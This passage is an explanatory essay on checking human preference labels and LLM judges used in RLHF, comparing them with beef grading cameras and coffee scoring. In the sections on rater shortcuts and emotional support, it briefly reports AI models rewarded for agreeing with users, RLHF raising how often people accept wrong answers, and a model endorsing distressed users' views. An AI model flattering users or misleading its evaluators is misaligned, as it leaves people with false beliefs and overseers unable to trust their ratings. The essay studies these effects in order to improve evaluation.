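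Starting from the taste tests also lets MSA discover which criteria are useless, even if graders can apply them very consistently. MSA used to screen beef by the colour of the meat, which shoppers care about, but dropped this after research found no link with eating quality. Some American beef brands reject carcasses with coarse marbling, although *Marbling Texture's Effects on Beef Palatability* (Vierck, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) found that consumers liked coarse marbling just as much as finer marbling.

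AI developers could test their own criteria in the same way. Suppose a developer instructs raters to reward answers with clear headings. The developer can ask a sample of real users whether each answer solved their problem, then check whether they say yes more often for answers with clear headings than for equally accurate and complete answers without them. If they don't, the developer should remove the criterion, even if raters agree on which answers meet it.

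The method is limited, though, because a tenant who has just read an answer about a worn carpet doesn't know whether the legal advice was correct, whereas someone who has just eaten a steak knows whether they enjoyed it.

### Describing a coffee and liking it

The Specialty Coffee Association, an international trade body, used to score coffee out of 100 on a form from 2004. Coffee with at least 80 points counted as "specialty". Tasters could note how strong a coffee's acidity was, but they gave points for how good they thought the acidity was. Two coffees could both score 85 although one was sharp and fruity and the other was mild and chocolatey, so a buyer who wanted coffee for milky drinks couldn't tell from the score which to order.

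In 2023 the association introduced the Coffee Value Assessment, which has separate forms for describing a coffee and for judging its quality. On the descriptive form, tasters rate the strength of qualities such as acidity and sweetness from 0 to 15 and tick the flavours they notice, without saying whether any of this is good. On the other form, they rate their impression of quality from 1 to 9. It can be reasonable to train tasters to give more similar descriptions, because a taster who misses a strong acidity has made an error. Disliking the acidity isn't an error, and training tasters to like it would make their scores less useful to customers who dislike it too.

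Beef research shows why ratings of a product's traits and ratings of how much people like it are both needed. *Drivers of Consumer Liking for Beef, Pork, and Lamb* describes an American study of 540 households in which some people preferred Choice steaks for their taste and others preferred Select because it was leaner. The two groups could still have agreed about which steak had more fat.

A rater's form could separate the two in the same way. For the two answers about the worn carpet, it might look like this:

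| Part of the form | Question | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Does it say who pays for ordinary wear? | Yes | Yes |
| Description | Does it contain a false statement? | None found | None found |
| Description | Does it give the tenant a next step? | No | Yes, a letter |
| Description | How detailed is it, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 4 |
| Liking | Which would you rather receive? | This one | |
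| Liking | Why? | "I only wanted to know who pays." | |

If another rater prefers the long answer but describes both answers the same way the first rater did, the two raters have different tastes, and the developer should keep both labels. If the other rater reports a false statement in the short answer, someone should check that claim before counting the preference. The developer can correct raters' descriptions without pressuring them to change their tastes.

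A rater who has just ticked "next step" for the long answer may feel obliged to prefer it, so half the raters should give their preference first.

### When there is no preference to record

The question about liking assumes that the rater likes one response more. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people readily answer questions they have no opinion about. They sort labels into four categories:

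- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something. One person rated the same accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the rater makes up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.
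- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure in the rating task, such as a rater not reading the response. When an AI merely repeated a user's question, one person gave it 47 and later 1.
- A **genuine preference** reflects something the rater really values. It should stay much the same over time and under different wording, fit the rater's other views, and predict what the rater actually chooses.

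Researchers have proposed four tests of whether a rater's answers reflect a real preference. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare the rater's answers to several items about the same value. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, meaning the rater had no real opinion, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, meaning the rater formed it while answering. None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, such as one who always reads "helpful" as "comforting."

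About a fifth of similar pairs in PRISM got inconsistent ratings, and 44 of these inconsistent pairs involved the same reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These counts are weak evidence about what the raters were thinking. The researchers assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They then cite as support for their categories that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude, but their method made that result almost inevitable. People in PRISM also saw replies from several models at once, so the same greeting might deserve a higher score when the replies beside it were worse.

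Their figure of 18.6% for the harm verdicts that changed after filtering seems to come from adding two separate counts. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 (about 11%) changed verdict when only the more consistent half of raters counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had removed half of the raters at random, but they don't report that comparison. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

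Still, the tests are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would cost another $250. If most raters contradict themselves on a pair, the developer can record it as a tie.

When raters have no preference and choose at random, their choices tend to cancel out. They distort the results more when they all use the same shortcut, such as picking the response that looks more thorough.

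### What raters reward by accident

There is good evidence that raters use shortcuts such as length and formatting when they judge quality. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, estimated how style affected visitors' votes. Longer responses won more often, and headings, bold text and lists had smaller effects. Some longer responses may have deserved to win, so the extra votes were not necessarily all mistakes. But *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that training a model to maximise length alone reproduced most of the gains from ordinary RLHF, when language models judged the responses in place of people.

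An assertive tone can hide factual errors from raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Compared with expert checks, ordinary raters missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Raters also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that responses matching a user's stated views were more likely to win in existing preference data.

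Training can make these weaknesses worse. In 2024 Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to hard questions. After RLHF, the answers were no more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

Check items in which the flawed response is longer half the time can also show how much a developer's own raters care about length. Suppose raters choose the correct response 85% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter. In log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model, these are 1.73 and 0.62:

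effect of being correct = (1.73 + 0.62) / 2 = 1.18

effect of being longer = (1.73 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.56

These raters raise their ratings nearly half as much for a longer response as for a correct one. The same design can also measure the effects of confidence, formatting and agreement with the user.

### What emotional support can hide

Some shortcomings are hard to see even when people look for them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6's responses to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The study distinguished comforting the person from endorsing their view of events. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she doesn't care, "that must have hurt" is comfort, while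 "she obviously doesn't care about you" is endorsement.

Both roles made the model more comforting. But as a "friend" it endorsed people's interpretations more often and suggested alternatives less often, while as a "therapist" it did the reverse.

The researchers then showed 90 of the responses to 94 American adults, about three per response. These raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Two people with clinical training had separately checked 60 of the responses. In the 30 cases where both experts found a form of endorsement, a majority of the ordinary raters noticed it in only 18 (60%), although the researchers had asked them about it directly.

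With only 30 cases, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. The experts also agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (weighted kappa 0.40), so their verdict isn't a firm standard. The raters were reading strangers' posts, and someone in distress might be better or worse at noticing endorsement. The study didn't follow anyone to see whether endorsement did harm, and sometimes the user is right that the sister doesn't care. The study does show that a helpfulness score can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes in a way a developer would want to know about.

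### Four ways to check a label

A developer can check whether labels are valid by comparing a few hundred of them with better evidence. The most direct evidence is what happens later. For the tenant, that might be whether the landlord returned the deposit. The developer would randomly give similar tenants one answer or the other and compare the results. If one answer raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the developer would need nearly 400 tenants per answer to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Outcomes are much easier to measure for tasks such as programming, where the developer can check whether the code works a week later. Return visits are a risky outcome to use, because flattery can also bring people back.

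A quicker test is for the developer to fact-check every claim in a sample of responses and count how often raters preferred the response with an error. This doesn't measure how well raters judge tone or usefulness, but it is the best place to start for the accuracy of legal or medical answers.

An expert with an hour and access to the sources can judge more than isolated facts. The expert shouldn't see the rater's choice first. Agreement with the expert understates raters' accuracy, because experts make mistakes too. If raters are right with probability a, the expert is right with probability e, and their errors are independent, then:

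agreement = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If raters agree with an expert on 77% of pairs and their errors are independent of the expert's, the raters' accuracy is 80% if the expert's is 95%, but 95% if the expert's is only 80%. Developers therefore need to know how accurate their experts are before blaming the raters. If a confident tone fools both, their errors aren't independent, and this calculation will make the raters look more accurate than they are.

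The last method is to ask the same people again once they know more. A rater picks one of the two answers, reads a verified account of the law and what each answer left out, and chooses again a few days later. If 15 of 100 raters switch from the long answer to the short one and only 3 switch the other way, the first labels were biased towards length. If 9 switch in each direction, the raters are probably just inconsistent. A second group that chooses again without the extra information would show how much switching to expect from inconsistency alone. This method suits questions of taste, where there is no expert or outcome to check the ratings against.

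### Can a preference be wrong?

One objection to all of this is that if RLHF is meant to give people what they prefer, a preference label can't be wrong, any more than a diner can be wrong about enjoying a steak. On this view, a developer who "corrects" labels is replacing users' preferences with its own.

The objection holds for some labels. People who prefer lean Select beef aren't making a mistake, and a grade that ranks Choice higher doesn't help them. If a tenant knows the law, has read both answers and still wants the short one, an expert has no grounds to overrule that preference.

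Most labels come from raters rather than the people who will use the answer. A rater who picks the longer answer to a tenant's question because it looks thorough may be wrong about what the tenant wants. Even people's own preferences usually depend on beliefs that can be false. A tenant may prefer an answer with a false deadline because they think the deadline is real. Once they learn it isn't, they will say they chose badly, so the label is wrong by their own standard. A label also doesn't record a preference anyone could respect if the rater would have chosen differently ten minutes later for no reason.

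Emotional support is the hardest case, because someone may know that a response only takes their side and want it anyway. A developer might still decide to train the model to offer another view of the sister's behaviour. That could be a good decision, but it is a judgement about the person's welfare, and the developer should say so instead of calling the label an error.

A developer could also easily abuse the appeal to what people would want if they knew more, by dismissing any inconvenient preference as uninformed. The developer should decide in advance what information raters will see before choosing again, let someone outside the team check that the information is fair, and accept the second choice whatever it is.

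## Letting machines grade

Developers often use LLM judges in place of human raters. Cong and colleagues point out that developers usually check a judge by seeing whether its scores correlate with people's or its choices match theirs. A judge's scores can correlate well with people's and still be wrong. USDA, which approved its first cameras for grading beef in 2006, tests them much more strictly. The current version of its test, *Instrument Approval Process* (2025), would also work for LLM judges with a few changes.

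### How USDA tests a camera

The camera photographs the cut ribeye, and its software estimates a marbling score on a scale where each degree of marbling covers 100 points. The manufacturer submits two identical cameras for testing, and both have to pass.

Three senior USDA graders score each carcass independently, to the nearest 10 points, and their average becomes the official score. USDA drops the carcass from the test if any grader's score is 50 points or more from that average. The trials take place at normal line speed in at least two plants in different regions, with about 2,000 carcasses per plant, ranging from very lean to heavily marbled.

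USDA then ranks the carcasses by official score and assigns every second one to a calibration set. The manufacturer gets the official scores for this set and can use them to tune its software. The rest are for the test, which has these limits for marbling:

| What USDA measures | Limit | Fault that a correlation can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | For 95% of carcasses, all three readings are within 20 points of their mean | A second picture of the same carcass gives a different score |
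| Average error | Within 10 points of zero | The camera scores everything too high or too low |
| Scatter (standard deviation of the errors) | At most 35 points | Errors are large, but the carcasses differ even more |
| Slope of the errors | Within 0.075 of zero | The camera shrinks or exaggerates differences |

A camera that scored every carcass 60 points too high would correlate perfectly with the experts, but it would grade a carcass that should score 350 as Choice, which starts at 400. The limit on average error rules out such a camera.

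Scatter needs its own limit because a correlation depends on the mix of carcasses as well as on the camera. In the mix that USDA requires, marbling scores have a standard deviation of roughly 140 points. A camera with a scatter of 70 points, twice the limit, would still have a correlation of about 0.9. A camera with a scatter of 35 points would reach 0.97 on this mix, but only about 0.64 if all the carcasses fell within a single degree of marbling.

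To find the slope, USDA plots each error (the camera's score minus the experts' average) against the midpoint between the two scores and fits a straight line. A slope of −0.075 means the camera reports a 100-point difference as about 93 points. Plotting the errors against the experts' scores alone would make even a good camera seem to shrink differences, because the carcasses with the highest expert scores include some that the experts overrated.

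Repeatability matters because a plant can take another picture. USDA's Office of Inspector General reported in *FSIS' and AMS' Field-Level Workforce Challenges* (2013) that plants re-imaged carcasses hoping for a higher grade and always kept the highest score. USDA allowed three new images per carcass. A camera that barely meets the repeatability limit has a random error of about 10 points, so the best of three pictures would be about 9 points too high on average. If the whole permitted scatter of 35 points were random, the best of three would average about 30 points too high.

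### The same test for an LLM judge

Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and one grade corresponds to one degree of marbling. The limits become 0.2 for repeatability, 0.1 for average error and 0.35 for scatter, while the slope limit stays at 0.075. Here are eight invented responses:

| Response | Experts' average | Judge's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
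| C | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| E | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| F | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| G | 4.5 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| H | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The correlation is 0.999, and the judge puts all eight responses in the right order. The average error is zero and the scatter is 0.26, so the judge passes those two conditions. But the slope is −0.23, three times the limit, because the judge scores bad responses too high and good ones too low.

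This does no harm if the developer only wants to know which response is best, but it matters when the scores themselves are used. A developer who keeps only responses scoring at least 4.5 would lose G, and if a new model improved by one point on the experts' scale, the judge's scores would rise by only about 0.8. This error is easy to correct. The developer can use a calibration set to work out how much to stretch the judge's scores, then check the result on responses that weren't used to make the correction.

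The slope condition would also catch a judge that gives nearly everything an average mark. Yeadon and colleagues' essay study showed that such a judge can have a small average error even if it can't tell good work from bad.

A repeatability test should vary things that ought not to affect the score. Cong and colleagues ran their judges at a setting that removes random choice from the output, so scoring the same text again should give the same result and would be a weak test. To test a grading camera's repeatability, USDA normally has the operator place it on the carcass three times instead of triggering it three times in one position. That is a better test because, according to Cargill (2023), a large meat packer, placement causes more variation than differences between cameras do. The developer of an LLM judge could similarly reorder the criteria, reword the instructions or change the formatting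 of the response.

The scatter limit is harder to apply to helpfulness, because people agree less about it than about marbling. If each expert's score is typically off by 0.7 points, the average of three experts is off by 0.4, and even a perfect judge would exceed the limit of 0.35. Averaging twelve experts per response would reduce the error to 0.2. A cheaper approach is to measure how far a fourth expert's scores fall from the average of the other three, and require the judge to come at least as close.

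### What dropping disputed items hides

Suppose the three experts give a carcass marbling scores of 360, 400 and 470. The highest score is 60 points above the average of 410, so USDA excludes the carcass from the test. This makes sense for testing whether a camera can measure marbling, since an average of such different scores is a poor standard. But the camera will also have to grade carcasses like this one in the plant, and the test can't show how well it grades them.

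The rule probably drops few beef carcasses, about 4% if each expert's typical error is 25 points. For helpfulness, with a typical error of 0.7 on a 5-point scale, the equivalent rule would remove about two thirds of the responses. If the judge's typical error were 0.3 on the remaining third and 0.9 on the removed responses, the test would measure an error of 0.3, but the judge's typical error in real use, on all responses, would be about 0.75.

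Whole-number scores make this worse. If two experts give a response a 3 and the third gives it a 4, the third score is 0.67 from the average, so the response is excluded. Only responses that all three experts scored the same would be kept. The experts should therefore score in tenths, as USDA's experts in effect do.

Some of the responses left out of the test would be ones on which people want different things. A judge gives each of these a single score, and if the test leaves them all out, nobody will notice whose taste that score reflects. For example, if half the experts prefer the short answer about the worn carpet and half prefer the letter, but the judge picks the letter every time, its scores reflect the taste of only half the experts. The developer should publish the share of responses it dropped and report the judge's scores on them separately.

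### Which people should the machine match?

When USDA introduced cameras to grade beef, its experts and its ordinary graders turned out to have different standards. In 2006 a panel of experts graded thousands of carcass images, and USDA set the cameras' grade boundaries to match the panel's grades. The cameras then gave lower marbling scores than the graders in the plants did, according to Beef Research's *Relationships of USDA camera based quality grades to beef palatability*, and packers wouldn't use them.

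The industry analysed its own data and proposed lower boundaries. USDA commissioned another study, but the inspector general found that the experts in it had seen each camera score before giving their own, which may have biased them. Official grading with cameras began in 2009 with these boundaries:

| Grade | Minimum camera score, from the 2006 panel | Minimum finally adopted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
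| Prime | 695 | 638 | 57 |
| Choice | 395 | 381 | 14 |
| Select | 295 | 283 | 12 |

In the audit, the inspector general said that the lower boundaries might be correct, but that if the original ones were more accurate, consumers could be overpaying by more than $375 million a year. That figure came from multiplying USDA's own estimate that the original boundaries would have cost $14.33 per carcass by the 26.2 million carcasses graded in 2006. It shows how large the overpayment could be, but not whether anyone overpaid.

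The audit recommended that independent experts, such as academics and consumer advocates, review the system and that USDA publish how it had reached its decisions. USDA agreed to an outside review and a public summary. The American Meat Science Association, a professional society, did the review. It concluded that cameras were much more consistent than graders and sorted carcasses well by expected eating quality, according to The National Provisioner. In August 2014 USDA asked for public comments on the review. It received seven about cameras, including one that asked it to keep the grade boundaries and another that asked it to reconsider the boundary for Prime. USDA made only administrative changes at that point.

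Beef Research also reports that the old and new boundaries separated steaks by taste about equally well. This is weak support for the change, because only carcasses between an old boundary and a new one get a different grade. If the 718 carcasses in that study were spread evenly over the seven degrees of marbling, about 85 would have changed grade.

The dispute continued in 2023, when Cargill argued that an expert panel had "never worked" as a baseline and that cameras should match the graders on the line, so that switching to a camera doesn't change the grades. Cargill profits from higher grades, but sudden changes in grading do disrupt contracts and prices. Cargill also suggested measuring fat chemically as a more scientific standard, which would be a good way to find out whether the panel or the line graders are right about marbling. USDA's 2025 test still uses the expert panel.

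A developer will face the same choice if its LLM judge agrees with experts but gives lower scores than its ordinary raters. Lowering the pass mark would keep this year's results in line with last year's, but would also preserve any mistakes the raters were making. The developer should first test the experts and the ordinary raters on responses with verified errors. If the experts are right, the developer should keep their standard and rescore some old responses, so readers can see how much of the drop comes from the stricter standard. Subtracting one number may not be enough, since the reduction at Prime in the table was about four times the reduction at Choice.

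### The 2025 cameras and who can overrule them

In August 2025, USDA approved three new cameras, bringing the total to five. One uses a Google Pixel 7a phone and is approved to estimate only marbling. The other two, from JBT Marel and the Australian firm MEQ, are also approved to estimate ribeye area and yield (USDA 2025). MEQ's trials covered more than 10,000 carcasses over about a year, according to Food Processing's *USDA certification for Aussie agtech firm MEQ*. JBT Marel's camera has seven lasers that check its placement and how the carcass was cut. Cargill tried seven-laser software in Canada and said that operator warnings and errors fell from over 5% to 1.5% within a few weeks.

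Under USDA's *Data Requirements* (2024), the USDA grader, not the camera, decides the official grade. Each time the grader overrides the camera, the plant must send USDA the size of the disagreement and the camera's images of the ribeye.

The error needed to justify an override has changed several times. At the time of the 2013 audit, graders could overrule a marbling score only if they thought it was off by at least 100 points, and many found this frustrating. USDA lowered the minimum to 40 points in October 2015. *Post Implementation Override Study* (Yates and Horne, 2016) followed ten plants for the next six months. Graders changed the grade of 0.94% of 4.36 million carcasses, and lowered grades more than four times as often as they raised them.

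The override rate halved during the study, from 1.63% in the first week to 0.81% in the last. Yates and Horne think graders overrode the camera more at first because they knew USDA was watching. But the graders may also have become used to accepting the camera's score, which would be concerning. Only blind regrading could distinguish these explanations.

In November 2017 USDA lowered the limit again, to 20 points, according to WLJ's *Changes come to grading cameras* (2017). In 2023 Cargill described the same limit for raising a grade on the moving line, and a 40-point limit for carcasses set aside for a second look. Under the 2026 rules, certified plant employees override the camera's marbling score if their own assessment differs from it by at least 40 points and the difference changes the grade.

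A low limit lets people correct more of the machine's errors, but also introduce more of their own. Suppose the camera correctly scores a carcass at 410, just inside Choice, and the grader's typical error is 30 points. The grader will wrongly downgrade the carcass to Select about 25% of the time with a limit of 20 points, 9% with a limit of 40, and almost never with a limit of 100.

A reviewer should be able to overrule any score from an LLM judge by pointing to a specific error, such as a false deadline the judge missed, but not because of a slightly different impression of quality. The developer should also have people score a random sample without seeing the judge's scores, because overrides reveal only the errors somebody noticed. Cargill says that a grader can take a camera out of service after lowering the grade of 10% of carcasses in one turn on the line. A developer could set a similar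 limit for its judge, based on the blind sample.

The inspector general also found that some plants used the camera to grade for Choice but asked human graders to decide which carcasses qualified for Certified Angus Beef, a premium brand. One official estimated that this got 2% to 3% more carcasses into the brand. A developer could gain in the same way by choosing between human raters and an LLM judge after seeing which scores its model higher, so it should commit to one before testing.

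### LLM judges against human raters in 2026

A machine can make mistakes and still grade better than the people it replaces. In an Australian trial, a camera's marbling scores explained 68% of the variation in an expert's scores, compared with 61% for the plant's own graders, according to AMPC's *Training the E+V grading camera*. Cargill doubts that three to five human graders would pass USDA's test for cameras. Developers who test an AI judge should give some of their human raters the same test.

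Cong and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models in more detail than a correlation does. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's scores for news summaries and another to the scores of 17 LLM judges, estimating each rater's severity. Because the models were fitted separately, the results can't show whether the LLM judges were stricter than the people. Sachdeva and Boudol could make that comparison in their hate speech study because they put both groups on one scale.

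Cong and colleagues compared which summaries people and LLM judges found hard to judge. They called a judgement hard if, even after allowing for severity, a group's scores were further than usual from what their statistical model predicted. People and LLM judges agreed moderately on the quality of the summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but the correlation was only 0.09 for which judgements were hard.

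| Quality judged | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the source article supports the summary's claims) | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

The LLM judges had the most trouble checking facts against the source, while people had the most trouble with coherence. So another problem with dropping the items that experts dispute is that the remaining items may still be hard for the LLM judge. For the same reason, a developer can't use disagreement among LLM judges to find the responses on which people would disagree.

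Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that are easy for them but hard for LLM judges. These made up 23% of all judgements but were difficult to identify in advance. Given one such case and one other, a classifier based on features such as length and the number of digits picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having people or a separate tool check all factual claims would be simpler and more reliable.

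These results may not apply to the best judges in 2026. All 17 judges were small open-weight models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and they judged only news summaries. The bigger models in the group had just as large a gap on consistency, but a much stronger model with access to search might not have it. A developer should test its own judge on each kind of task.

### When the software changes

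In 2017, an approved camera update caused trouble across the beef industry. Nemetz's *USDA Says Graders Can Override Camera Errors* reports that nine plants, which processed half of the country's grain-fed cattle, were using a new camera model. Graders began to override it more often than usual. Drovers' *CAB Insider* reports that the new cameras seemed to grade more generously than the old ones, and that USDA decided to adjust them after a "sameness test". USDA recalibrated them in the autumn and adjusted them again about two weeks later. A USDA official told the industry that the problems had "minor impacts". Cargill recalls that grading fell by about 10% during those two weeks.

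Today's limits could allow a smaller version of the same problem. If the old camera scores 10 points too high on average and the new one 10 points too low, both pass, but replacing the old one lowers scores by an average of 20 points. In the mix of carcasses USDA uses for its test, a drop of that size would move about 5% of all carcasses from Choice to Select. A new version therefore needs a direct comparison with the old one as well as a test against experts.

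Under the 2025 procedure, any change to hardware or software that can affect the camera's measurements makes it a new instrument, which must go through the full test. Manufacturers must ask before making such a change and keep every version of the code with the reasons for each revision. For minor upgrades, they can compare the new version with an approved camera instead of with experts. This saves work, but small errors can build up over a series of upgrades, as they would if USDA copied each year's cotton samples from the previous year's.

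Cameras must also pass a check at the start of every shift by correctly reading printed cards with known marbling scores. If a camera fails twice, USDA requires staff to restart it and let it warm up before a third attempt. The check can reveal a broken camera but not every error on real beef. Yates and Horne found almost no relation between the card readings and how often graders overrode the camera. The inspector general described one camera that read 20 points high for months and wasn't corrected because the error was within the tolerance.

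An LLM judge can change more easily than a camera. The company that runs the model may update or withdraw it, and the developer's own staff may edit the prompt. The developer should use a fixed version of the model where possible, treat any new prompt, reference examples or settings as a software change, and record which version produced each score. Rescoring the same 50 responses every day would reveal an unannounced change. The developer also needs fresh responses with expert scores, because a judge can score the familiar 50 consistently and still do badly on new kinds of work.

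Before switching to a new judge, the developer should repeat the full test against experts and have both judges score the same responses. If the two judges' scores for a response typically differ by 0.5 points, about 100 responses are enough to measure the average difference to within 0.1, and about 400 to within 0.05. The developer should also check whether the difference changes as scores rise, because two judges with the same average can still score the best and worst responses differently.
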